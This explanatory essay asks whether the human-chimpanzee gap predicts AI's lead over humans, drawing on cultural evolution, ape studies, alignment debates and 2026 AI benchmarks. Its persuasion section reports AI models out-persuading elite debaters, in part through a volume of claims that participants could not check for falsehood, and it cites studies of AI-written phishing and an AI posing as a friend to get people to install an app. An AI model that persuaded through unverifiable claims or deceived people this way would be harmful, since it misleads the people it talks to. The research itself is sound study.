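Humans have larger brains than chimpanzees and inherit far more knowledge, and neither advantage alone would have produced civilisation. People cut off from inherited skills often can't feed themselves, and apes raised in human homes have never learned to talk or build as humans do. The achievements of the two species are therefore a poor guide to the difference between one human mind and one chimpanzee mind. This weakens the claim that AI could surpass humans by at least as much as humans surpass chimpanzees, because that claim is about what a single better mind could do.

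### Explorers who starved

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the best-known case for shared knowledge in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), where he attributes the human advantage to cumulative culture. Each generation learns skills from the one before, improves some, loses others and passes on what remains. Eventually people have tools and techniques that nobody could have worked out in a single lifetime.

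Much of his evidence concerns capable people who lacked local knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia. They ate nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, but did not prepare it the way local people did to make it safe. Both men wasted away and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in.

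*How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes a similar failure in Panama. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain took a party of 27 Americans into the Darien forest, ignoring the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. When their fishhook broke, they could not make another, and they could not build the canoes and fish traps that the Cuna used. They got sick from eating poisonous plants and a toad, and the acid in palm nuts dissolved their teeth. Six men died before a British team with Cuna guides rescued the others.

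People can also depend on a technique without knowing what it does. Traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease caused by niacin deficiency. When researchers asked about the ash, the cooks said it was just their custom and wasn't necessary.

These cases are good evidence that one person cannot quickly rebuild the knowledge a society has accumulated. They are weaker evidence about raw intelligence, because the explorers had weeks to learn what foragers learn over decades. King's survival also depended on fitting into another group and living by its skills, which humans do unusually well.

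### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Comparing young children with apes helps separate the effect of bigger brains from that of shared knowledge, since young children haven't yet absorbed much culture. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old and lived in African sanctuaries. The children had been talking for about a year.

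Each participant completed 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, and six were about other individuals, such as following someone's gaze. The children should have done better on both kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans have a special talent for learning from others.

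| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward as its container moves | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Judging quantities after more is added | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
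| Understanding what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children matched the chimpanzees overall on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use these skills to acquire most of their other abilities. But the children also did better than the apes on tasks that required them to infer a hidden cause, such as what was making a noise. The researchers noted that humans may instead be better at reasoning about unseen causes in general, including other people's intentions.

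The tie on physical tasks is less informative than it looks. Participants could succeed by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and guessing shrinks the difference between groups' scores. For example, if two groups scored 85% and 61% on a two-choice test, the first would have known the answer about 70% of the time and the second about 22%.

The tests may also be too easy to show the benefits of a larger brain. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable to those of the apes. A long-tailed macaque's brain is about a sixth the size of a chimpanzee's. If a sixfold difference in brain size barely affects the scores, equal scores for chimpanzees and toddlers don't rule out a large difference in reasoning.

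Critics have also questioned the social scores. In *Fair Testing of Apes*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (2007) objected that humans tested both the children and the apes, so only the children had a tester of their own species. A review by David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins, as described by New Hampshire Public Radio, points out that apes often take such tests through cage bars, and that most have missed the early exposure to human gestures that children get. In this study, though, both groups faced the experimenter through a barrier, and the chimpanzees had grown up in close contact with their human keepers. Herrmann and colleagues add that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no significant effect of the tester's species. In another reply to critics, *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, Tomasello and Call report some evidence that apes raised by humans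 have more skills than wild ones. That supports the critics' view that upbringing matters, but upbringing probably can't explain a gap of 86% to 10%.

Wobber and colleagues (2014) later gave 14 similar tasks to young children, chimpanzees and bonobos. Children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks at age two, but by four the children were ahead and the apes had hardly improved. Four-year-olds haven't been to school, so this counts against the idea that schooling creates the whole difference. But they have had two more years of conversation and teaching than two-year-olds, so the result doesn't show how much they would have achieved without that help.

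Adult humans don't beat chimpanzees at everything either. Collins's (2016) review, *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, describes trained chimpanzees that recall the positions of briefly flashed digits better than people do. But those chimpanzees had practised far more, and in 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found that people who practised the task could match the best-known chimpanzee.

### Population size and tools

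Henrich argues that inventions come from "collective brains", groups of people who share ideas, and that larger groups therefore have more complex tools. In 2004 he used a mathematical version of this argument to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have lost some technologies after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. They numbered only a few thousand, and between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago they stopped making bone tools and largely stopped eating fish.

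In his model, everyone in a population of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, by a typical amount α. Copies also vary by an amount β, so a few turn out better. The average skill then changes each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill grows only if the population N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577), because a large population is more likely to produce an unusually good copy. If α is seven times β, maintaining the skill takes about 620 people. For a skill that is harder to copy, with α nine times β, it takes about 4,600. A shrinking population would therefore lose its most difficult skills first.

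Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in 2010 on ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types of tool for getting food from the sea, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people and 5.5 times as many types of tool, so each doubling of the population went with about a quarter more types. But the relationship is loose. The Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19 types, fewer than Tikopia, which had 1,500 people.

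In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues rejected the theory. They argued that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the most skilled person, and that the number of tools hunter-gatherers have depends more on climate and the risk of going hungry than on population size. Henrich and others replied that the critics should have counted neighbouring groups too, because a small group in regular contact with its neighbours can draw on their knowledge. Experiments support Henrich on a small scale. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and the larger groups were better at keeping and improving the designs.

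Population size probably affects how fast knowledge accumulates, though nobody has measured the effect well. To the extent that population produced the gap between chimpanzees and humans, the gap doesn't show what a better single mind could do, since the advantage comes from having many minds in contact. But population can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees have lived in the thousands for millions of years without building up anything like human technology.

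### Apes raised by people

If culture were the only difference, a chimpanzee raised among humans should learn what human children learn. The University of Portsmouth's *Apes' abilities misunderstood by decades of poor science* calls such adoption the clearest comparison available between the species, though it raises serious ethical problems.

Several researchers have tried to teach apes language. Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki from 1947 and spent years teaching her to speak, but she learned only about four words. Later teams used signs or symbols because apes have poor control of their voices. In the 1970s, Herbert Terrace's team taught a chimpanzee called Nim 125 signs and recorded more than 19,000 combinations of them. Children's sentences get longer as their vocabulary grows, but the average length of Nim's utterances stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs, and Terrace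 concluded that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers.

The most successful ape at learning language was Kanzi, a bonobo who picked up symbols as an infant while researchers tried to teach his adoptive mother. In a study published in 1993, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues tested him on 660 spoken requests, many of them odd enough that he couldn't have heard them before. He carried out 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. But the girl went on to speak in full sentences, while Kanzi, who died in 2025, mostly used one symbol at a time to ask for things.

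Human children can build a language that nobody taught them. Deaf children in Nicaragua had no common sign language until a school in Managua brought many of them together in the late 1970s. They developed one within about a decade, and the youngest newcomers made its grammar more systematic. They needed one another to do this, and they lived in a society full of other human inventions. But unlike Kanzi, who heard English for decades, they had no adult language to copy.

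The brain therefore had to change before human culture was possible, but this only partly supports the argument about AI. The difference between Kanzi and a child could be the ability to copy accurately and combine symbols freely, which a fairly small change in the brain might have produced. If so, the gap includes a real difference between individual minds, but that difference came from a change in design and would not show what a larger brain or model of the same design would gain.

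### Whether culture made brains grow

Culture and brain size could also have driven each other's growth. Henrich argues that once useful knowledge started to accumulate, people who could store more of it had more children, so brains grew, and larger brains could then hold more culture. In 2018 Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues simulated this process and found that it could keep reinforcing itself, as it seems to have done in humans, but only under certain conditions, including accurate copying and an environment where knowledge brings large benefits.

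*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* compares this with another explanation for runaway brain growth, that people evolved larger brains to outwit one another. The researchers had children play a sharing game in which understanding a partner's mind could help them either learn or manipulate. According to Henrich's summary, the children used that understanding to learn, even when they lost something by doing so.

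Orangutans give some indirect support. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo orangutans of the Sumatran species, which is sociable in the wild, with those of the Bornean species, which is more solitary. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems even though zoos gave both species similar surroundings. This fits the idea that chances to learn from others favour intelligence in general, but the two islands also differ in how much food they offer, which could explain the result equally well.

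The timing is a problem for the idea that culture drove most of the brain's growth. In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools from 57 sites spanning 3.3 million years. Until about 1.8 million years ago, the tools took no more steps than apes or untrained people can manage. Over the next 1.2 million years the number rose slightly, to between four and seven. After about 600,000 years ago it rose quickly, to as many as 18. By then human ancestors already had brains of roughly 1,000 to 1,250 cubic centimetres, more than twice the size of an australopithecine's. Culture may have started accumulating much earlier, though, through skills that leave few traces, such as finding and preparing plants.

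The most recent model, by Mauricio González-Forero (2024), reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven human relatives without natural selection acting directly on brain size. In the model, brains grow because the genes that enlarge them also affect fertility later in life. This link appears only when finding food is hard and learning keeps bringing benefits, as it would with cumulative culture. If he is right, the growth of human brains is weaker evidence than it seems that extra brain tissue was itself an advantage.

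Human brains have probably not grown in the last 30,000 years, and people invented farming, writing and spacecraft in that time, so growth in brain size doesn't explain these inventions. The difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees does partly explain why chimpanzees can't farm, write or build spacecraft.

### Christiano on what evolution selected for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that the gap is misleading for another reason. He thinks evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or passing on knowledge, so they are unsurprisingly bad at these things, and small changes could have made their descendants far better at them. If evolution had been selecting for technology all along, the gap would be strong evidence that tripling a brain's size and adjusting it slightly greatly expands its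 abilities. Christiano also notes that humans are much less impressive when compared with chimpanzees only on the things chimpanzees evolved to do.

AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model useful. They would add an ability early if it were cheap to add and worth a lot of money, so Christiano expects AI to improve more smoothly than human ancestors did.

Christiano's argument is about how sudden progress will be, and smooth progress can still go very far. It does undermine treating the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a floor for AI's advantage, because part of that gap came from selecting for a neglected ability, which can't happen again if nothing important is being neglected. But evolution never selected people for physics or programming, and developers can train models directly for both, so a model might gain over humans in the same way that humans gained over chimpanzees.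 Christiano's argument therefore makes the size of the gap uninformative, but it doesn't show that AI's advantage will be smaller.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky on the cultural shift

In a written conversation with Yudkowsky (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), Richard Ngo said he had once been compelled by the argument that AI would improve suddenly because humans had done so by evolutionary standards. After studying the details, he thought the human jump came partly from a sharp cultural shift that won't recur in AI training. Models learn from human writing from the beginning, so they never go through a period without culture.

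Yudkowsky replied that "human brains don't scale and mesh", whereas developers can run more and more of an AI, and its parts can exchange information far more fully than people can by talking. Ngo answered that it was hard to make a trained network use more computing power. That objection was fair in 2021 but is much weaker now, since reasoning models routinely use extra computing power on hard problems, although the gains from it shrink quickly.

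They also disagreed about whether AI will cross thresholds of its own. Yudkowsky thinks the future of AI looks smooth only because nobody knows it yet, and that it will probably include some strange thresholds too. Ngo expects people to smooth them out by doing whatever AI can't do yet. He argues that human ancestors had nobody to fill in for them, and that they would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had taught them.

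Later in the conversation Ngo asked how much slower science would be if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower. Yudkowsky said that such a civilisation might never build human-level AI, because humans are "exactly the species that finds it barely possible to do science". He argued that if a less intelligent species could have done science, that species would be having the conversation instead. This would put humans near the bottom of the range of minds capable of science, with plenty of room above them. But humans had brains like ours for a very long time before they did any science. If the delay was cultural, a somewhat less capable species might have managed it with more time. Yudkowsky conceded that this wasn't obvious either way.

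The two also disagreed about how much inventing depends on individual insight. Ngo suggested that people could have improved ploughs and spears by tinkering but would never have found relativity that way. He thought early engines needed little deep theory, while Yudkowsky said steam engines didn't work until engineers understood heat mathematically. Henrich claims the opposite, that steam engines taught people about thermodynamics. The dates support Henrich on the first engines, since Thomas Newcomen's was pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. But James Watt's much better engine of the 1760s did rely on careful measurements of heat. Individual insight would therefore matter less for inventions reached by trial and error than for those that need a theory first.

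### Gains that can happen only once

Yudkowsky had taken up the cultural objection eight years earlier, as a chain of arguments and replies. He begins by noting that humans landed on the Moon, but they also far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate better. The more of the achievement is attributed to population size and writing, the less is left for better brains to explain.

An imagined opponent replies that these causes depend on one another. Even if a machine transferred skills directly between chimpanzees' brains, chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. The sceptic answers that speech and writing still changed how people's thinking accumulates. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, humans have already crossed it, so crossing it can't bring the same gain again.

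Yudkowsky next replies that humans may be "more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it". People can't hand a whole skill to someone else, or make thousands of copies of Einstein that share their thoughts, but AI systems might be able to do both. The sceptic responds that the first 1% could still have brought most of the benefit.

A simple formula shows how that could happen. Suppose that each of N people can build on a fraction c of everyone else's thinking. The thinking available to one person is then

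1 + c(N − 1).

With 100 million people, going from no sharing to 1% raises the total from 1 to about a million. Going from 1% to 99% multiplies it by only another 99. On the logarithmic curve, the second gain would be a third the size of the first, so on these assumptions the human gap would not be a minimum for what further sharing could add. The formula is also consistent with Yudkowsky's example, in which a thousand minds that share everything can't compete with 100 million that share 1%. Matching them would take about a million such minds, but that advantage would come from numbers, and none of the minds would need to be better than a person.

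He answers that real systems are noisier than the formula, so its conclusion may not hold. He adds that if speech was the one great threshold, it is hard to see why the printing press and the industrial revolution brought gains that seem much larger than those from speech or writing. The second point is good evidence against a single threshold, though coal, trade and a growing population also contributed to the industrial revolution.

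The sceptic can add that humans also crossed a threshold of abstraction, so that sharing, numbers and abstraction together explain nearly all of the gap and leave little for brain size or better algorithms to explain. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that humans crossed such thresholds, but he replies that every gain happens only once, just as the steam engine could be invented only once. He sees no reason to expect the gains to stop at humans, who can't add hardware to their brains, rewrite their own code or carry out very long chains of reasoning without errors. This makes further gains likely, but it doesn't show that any of them would be as large as the one between chimpanzees and humans. He also admits that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains.

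*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to testing whether more intelligence usually brings more power. It points out that leopards kill chimpanzees, though chimpanzees are smarter, and that the smartest animal in a place usually doesn't control it. Only humans do, which suggests that they crossed some dividing line. One commenter concludes that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so AI could only accumulate it faster. Another notes that even with the right chips and code, a language model trained in 1950 might have been able to do very little, because there was no internet to learn from.

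That comment suggests where AI's advantage in sharing knowledge could end. The largest Llama 3.1 model had read far more than any person could, and Meta could copy it exactly as many times as it liked. In 2024 it still trailed skilled people on most long tasks. Its reading gave it broad knowledge, but not a lead over people anything like the one people have over chimpanzees. To go well beyond people, a model also has to discover things nobody has written down, and its ability to do that depends on how well it thinks.

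## How much room there is above human ability

Lifting the brain's limits matters only if performance can exceed human ability, and in some tasks it clearly can. In 2026, AI systems persuaded strangers more effectively than champion debaters did, and solved nearly every problem in a set written to occupy research mathematicians for weeks. But most of the advantage measured so far comes from speed, volume and breadth. Whether a machine could understand something that people never can is a separate question, and much harder to test.

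### Whether people can understand anything

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people universal explainers. He argues that a mind able to create and criticise explanations can eventually understand anything that has an explanation, and that to deny this is to treat part of the world as supernatural. A machine might think faster or remember more, but people could make up the difference with computers and notebooks. If he is right, no possible mind could have ideas that are beyond humans in the way that human ideas are beyond chimpanzees.

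Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) includes the same idea as a "General Intelligence Theorem", under which any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. Egan's future therefore has human-level minds on fast computers and no superintelligences. Yudkowsky traces the idea to the Church-Turing thesis in computer science. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Given enough time, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. A person with a pencil can follow such rules too, and so could reproduce the thinking of any machine with enough time and paper.

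Yudkowsky replies with the example of a person who cannot learn linear algebra but could simulate von Neumann on paper without understanding any of it. He adds that an immortal mouse would pass the same test, as would most complex systems, so passing it can't be what sets human minds apart. He thinks the important ability is forming ideas suited to the problem at hand. In his view, a real threshold of generality would be the ability to build such ideas quickly for almost any solvable problem, perhaps by rewriting one's own code, and humans are still below it.

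Human understanding may be universal in the sense that a person and the paper together understand linear algebra, even if the person alone does not, but working this way is extremely slow. On Carlsmith's central estimate, one second of a brain's activity is equivalent to 10¹⁵ operations. A person who did one operation every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 300 million years to work through one second of von Neumann's thought. Universality in this sense is compatible with any practical difference between minds, including that between a mouse and a physicist.

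Deutsch makes a stronger claim, because he is talking about understanding rather than following rules. DYEL's *Ted Chiang's Understand*, the notes to a podcast episode, raises an awkward consequence of his theory, that the least intelligent person you know should be able to make new discoveries in quantum physics. Classroom experience suggests otherwise, but a defender can always reply that the pupil needed more time or interest, which makes the theory hard to refute. That reply also makes the theory less relevant to AI, since nobody lives long enough to learn an idea that would take a thousand years.

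In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that some insights require a brain of sufficient size and design, and that Egan seemed to disagree. For example, someone who solves a Rubik's Cube learns general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest in place. Yudkowsky would bet against anyone training a chimpanzee to solve the cube, let alone to grasp those ideas.

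He also mentioned the busy beaver problem, which asks how long a Turing machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. No single program can answer this for every number of states, which suggests to him that there are always new insights to find, though he calls the argument inconclusive. When he wrote, mathematicians had proved the answers for up to four states. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the answer for five is 47,176,870 steps. A larger mind might find more of the answers, but no computer could find them all. The example is good evidence that there is always more to discover, but only weak evidence that any particular discovery is beyond human ability.

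It would be a strange coincidence if the first kind of mind able to invent farming were also the highest possible kind. Defenders of universality reply that, if there is a threshold, the first species to cross it would build a civilisation before it had time to evolve much further, so we should expect to be only just above it. This explains our position only if the threshold exists, and it doesn't show that there are no other thresholds.

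Yudkowsky also considers an "end of science" argument, which he thinks is weak evidence. It holds that greater powers of abstraction might bring nothing new, because all the future technologies people can imagine seem to require only human ones. His judgment seems right, since people could hardly imagine a technology that depended on ideas they couldn't grasp.

### Tools and the limit set by chance

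Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues, for a different reason, that there is not much room above human ability. They say that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that biology does not limit it. Modern people differ little from their distant ancestors in body or brain, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that knowledge and tools have already made modern humans "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. They consider AI one more tool, so they see no useful sense in which it could be more intelligent than people who use it.

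That last claim is nearly true by definition, because a team can always hand the whole task to the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in chess the human on such a team can hardly do better than defer to the program. The team is then as strong as the machine, but the person has added nothing. The historical point is better, but brains barely changed over that period. It therefore shows how much tools can add to a fixed brain, but not what a better brain would have done with the same tools.

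Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", caused by chance, and that people are already close to it. Forecasting is their clearest example. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true probability is q, the average score is

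q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Part of a forecaster's average squared error (the Brier score) comes from chance in the event itself, and nobody can reduce that part. For an election in which the favourite really has a 60% chance of winning, it is 0.24. A forecaster who says 70% averages 0.25, only 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster. If experts usually come within ten points of the true probability, even a superintelligence could barely beat them on this score.

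The weakness in this argument is that q depends on what the forecaster knows. An election that looks like a coin toss to a newspaper reader may be fairly predictable to someone who has studied every local poll. The limit can also move as tools improve. Richard Alley, Kerry Emanuel and Fuqing Zhang reported in 2019 that a five-day weather forecast had become as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980. Satellites, better models and faster computers made this possible. Political forecasting may not improve as much, since people change their plans in response to forecasts and satellites can't measure their intentions.

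In its reply, the AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason to think humans have reached the limit. The best forecaster in a village would lose to the best in a city. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to be the limit. By 2010 it would have been superforecasters, the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and by 2020 teams of them. Evolution didn't select people for their scores on probabilistic forecasts, so it would be surprising if they had reached the best possible ones.

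The reply concedes in a footnote that the limits to forecasting are so poorly understood that they could be "exactly where we are now". A reader objected in the comments that athletes' records also keep falling, but by smaller and smaller amounts, which suggests a limit not far above the present best. That reasoning works for runners because their bodies change little from one generation to the next. It doesn't show where a machine's limit would be, though if chance sets the limit in forecasting, it would limit machines too.

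### Forecasting against trained people

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools.

The forecasting site Metaculus has tested something close to this in tournaments where companies and hobbyists enter bots that answer questions before anyone knows the outcome. It compares a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters. The score for a question is 100 × ln(a / b), where a is the probability the bots gave to what happened and b is the probability the professionals gave. The bots averaged −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −8.9 in the fourth, −17.7 in the first quarter of 2025 and −20.0 in the second. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome about 82% as much probability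 as the professionals did. The professionals won all four quarters, but the questions changed each time, so the figures don't prove that the gap was widening.

AI systems did better against a broader field. The British company Mantic entered its system in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to everyone, and it finished eighth among hundreds of entrants in the summer of 2025 and fourth that autumn. Most of the people it beat were not trained forecasters. The contest also rewards answering every question and updating the answers often, which is tedious for people but not for a program. Narayanan and Kapoor had said they weren't sure how much to allow for people's limited patience.

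The Forecasting Research Institute runs another comparison, ForecastBench, whose questions cover economic and weather data as well as politics. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model had 0.101. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a wide margin of error.

The tests of 2025 therefore did not refute the prediction. Developers have since replaced the tested models several times, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of autumn 2026. To refute the prediction, AI would have to beat teams of trained people by a clear margin on political questions, not just match them. If the answers to such questions depend mostly on chance, perhaps no system ever will.

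### Persuasion against experts

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of AI against skilled persuaders, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people.

Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, then exchanged text messages about it with a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes. Participants then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared the change with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic. The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, were paid to research them and competed for prizes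 of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

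During the eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and the best was still 4 points below the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to people.

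The lead depended on how much the AI could write. It sent an average of 294 words per message in less than a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to send 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell which partners were giving them false information. The tie doesn't quite prove that AI and debaters argue equally well, because the researchers told the AI to persuade by supplying information, and another approach might work better in messages of about 50 words.

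In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on policy views had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero.

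None of this tests the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. People give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity willingly. Research on fraud comes closer. Fredrik Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people and found that 54% clicked on the link when AI had written the message, the same share as for emails written by human experts. In a 2025 study by Gilad Gressel and colleagues, 22 people spent several days messaging an AI model and a person who each posed as a new friend. When the friend asked them to install a harmless app, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the person. The sample was tiny, and the human operators were not professional fraudsters, so the prediction remains open.

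The broader claim, that skilled people are near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, looks much weaker. Champion debaters moved opinion by 8 or 10 points when 13 or 14 points were possible in the same time, with the same audience and on policies the debaters had picked themselves. Speed mattered even in ordinary conversation, although Narayanan and Kapoor think it is irrelevant in most areas.

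### Mathematics in 2026

Chance plays no part in whether a proof is correct, so mathematics is a better place to look for a human ceiling. Tier 4, the top level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to a September report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish strong systems from one another.

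The problems come from many branches of mathematics, and a specialist in one would struggle with most of the others. Astra therefore has more breadth than any single mathematician. But somebody already knew the answer to each problem, so a perfect score doesn't show that a system can go beyond what mathematicians collectively know.

Open problems are a harder test. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, many still unanswered. When Epoch AI gave 2026 systems a fixed budget to work on open Erdős problems, they solved few of them. People had solved none of these problems, so even a few solutions go beyond existing human work, and the low success rate doesn't show a ceiling near the human level. How impressive the solutions are depends on how hard people had tried to find them, because some of Erdős's questions have attracted decades of effort and others hardly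 any.

OpenAI published a much larger body of new mathematics in October 2026, consisting of 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them. The Lean proofs show that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but people still have to judge whether the theorems are interesting and whether the formal statements express the intended claims.

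### Differences in kind and differences in speed

If AI differed from people in kind, it should be able to use some ideas that capable people cannot grasp, even with patient explanation. Chess has supplied a partial test. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were missing from human games and showed examples to four leading grandmasters. All four became better at solving positions that depended on those concepts, which suggests that people can learn at least some of what the program found.

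The coached debaters had the opposite experience. They could see exactly what the AI was doing and could have written any of its messages themselves in a few minutes. They lost because they couldn't write 300 words in a second, and understanding this disadvantage didn't help them.

Long proofs fall somewhere in between. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians understand the method, but nobody holds all the cases in mind, and most accept the result because they trust the checking. If a correct proof were a thousand times as long and had no pattern that a person could summarise, nobody would understand why the theorem was true. Deutsch could still say that people would understand it eventually, but that would make little difference to anyone who had to use the theorem in the meantime.

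The 2026 results are thus evidence of differences in speed, breadth and reliability. They are closer to what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence than to quality superintelligence, which is the kind relevant to the comparison with apes. They are weak evidence against a future difference in kind, because the systems learned mostly from human writing and their developers tested them on tasks that people had thought of. Chimpanzees could not have listed the things that humans can understand and chimpanzees cannot, and people have the same problem when they try to make such a list for a more capable machine.
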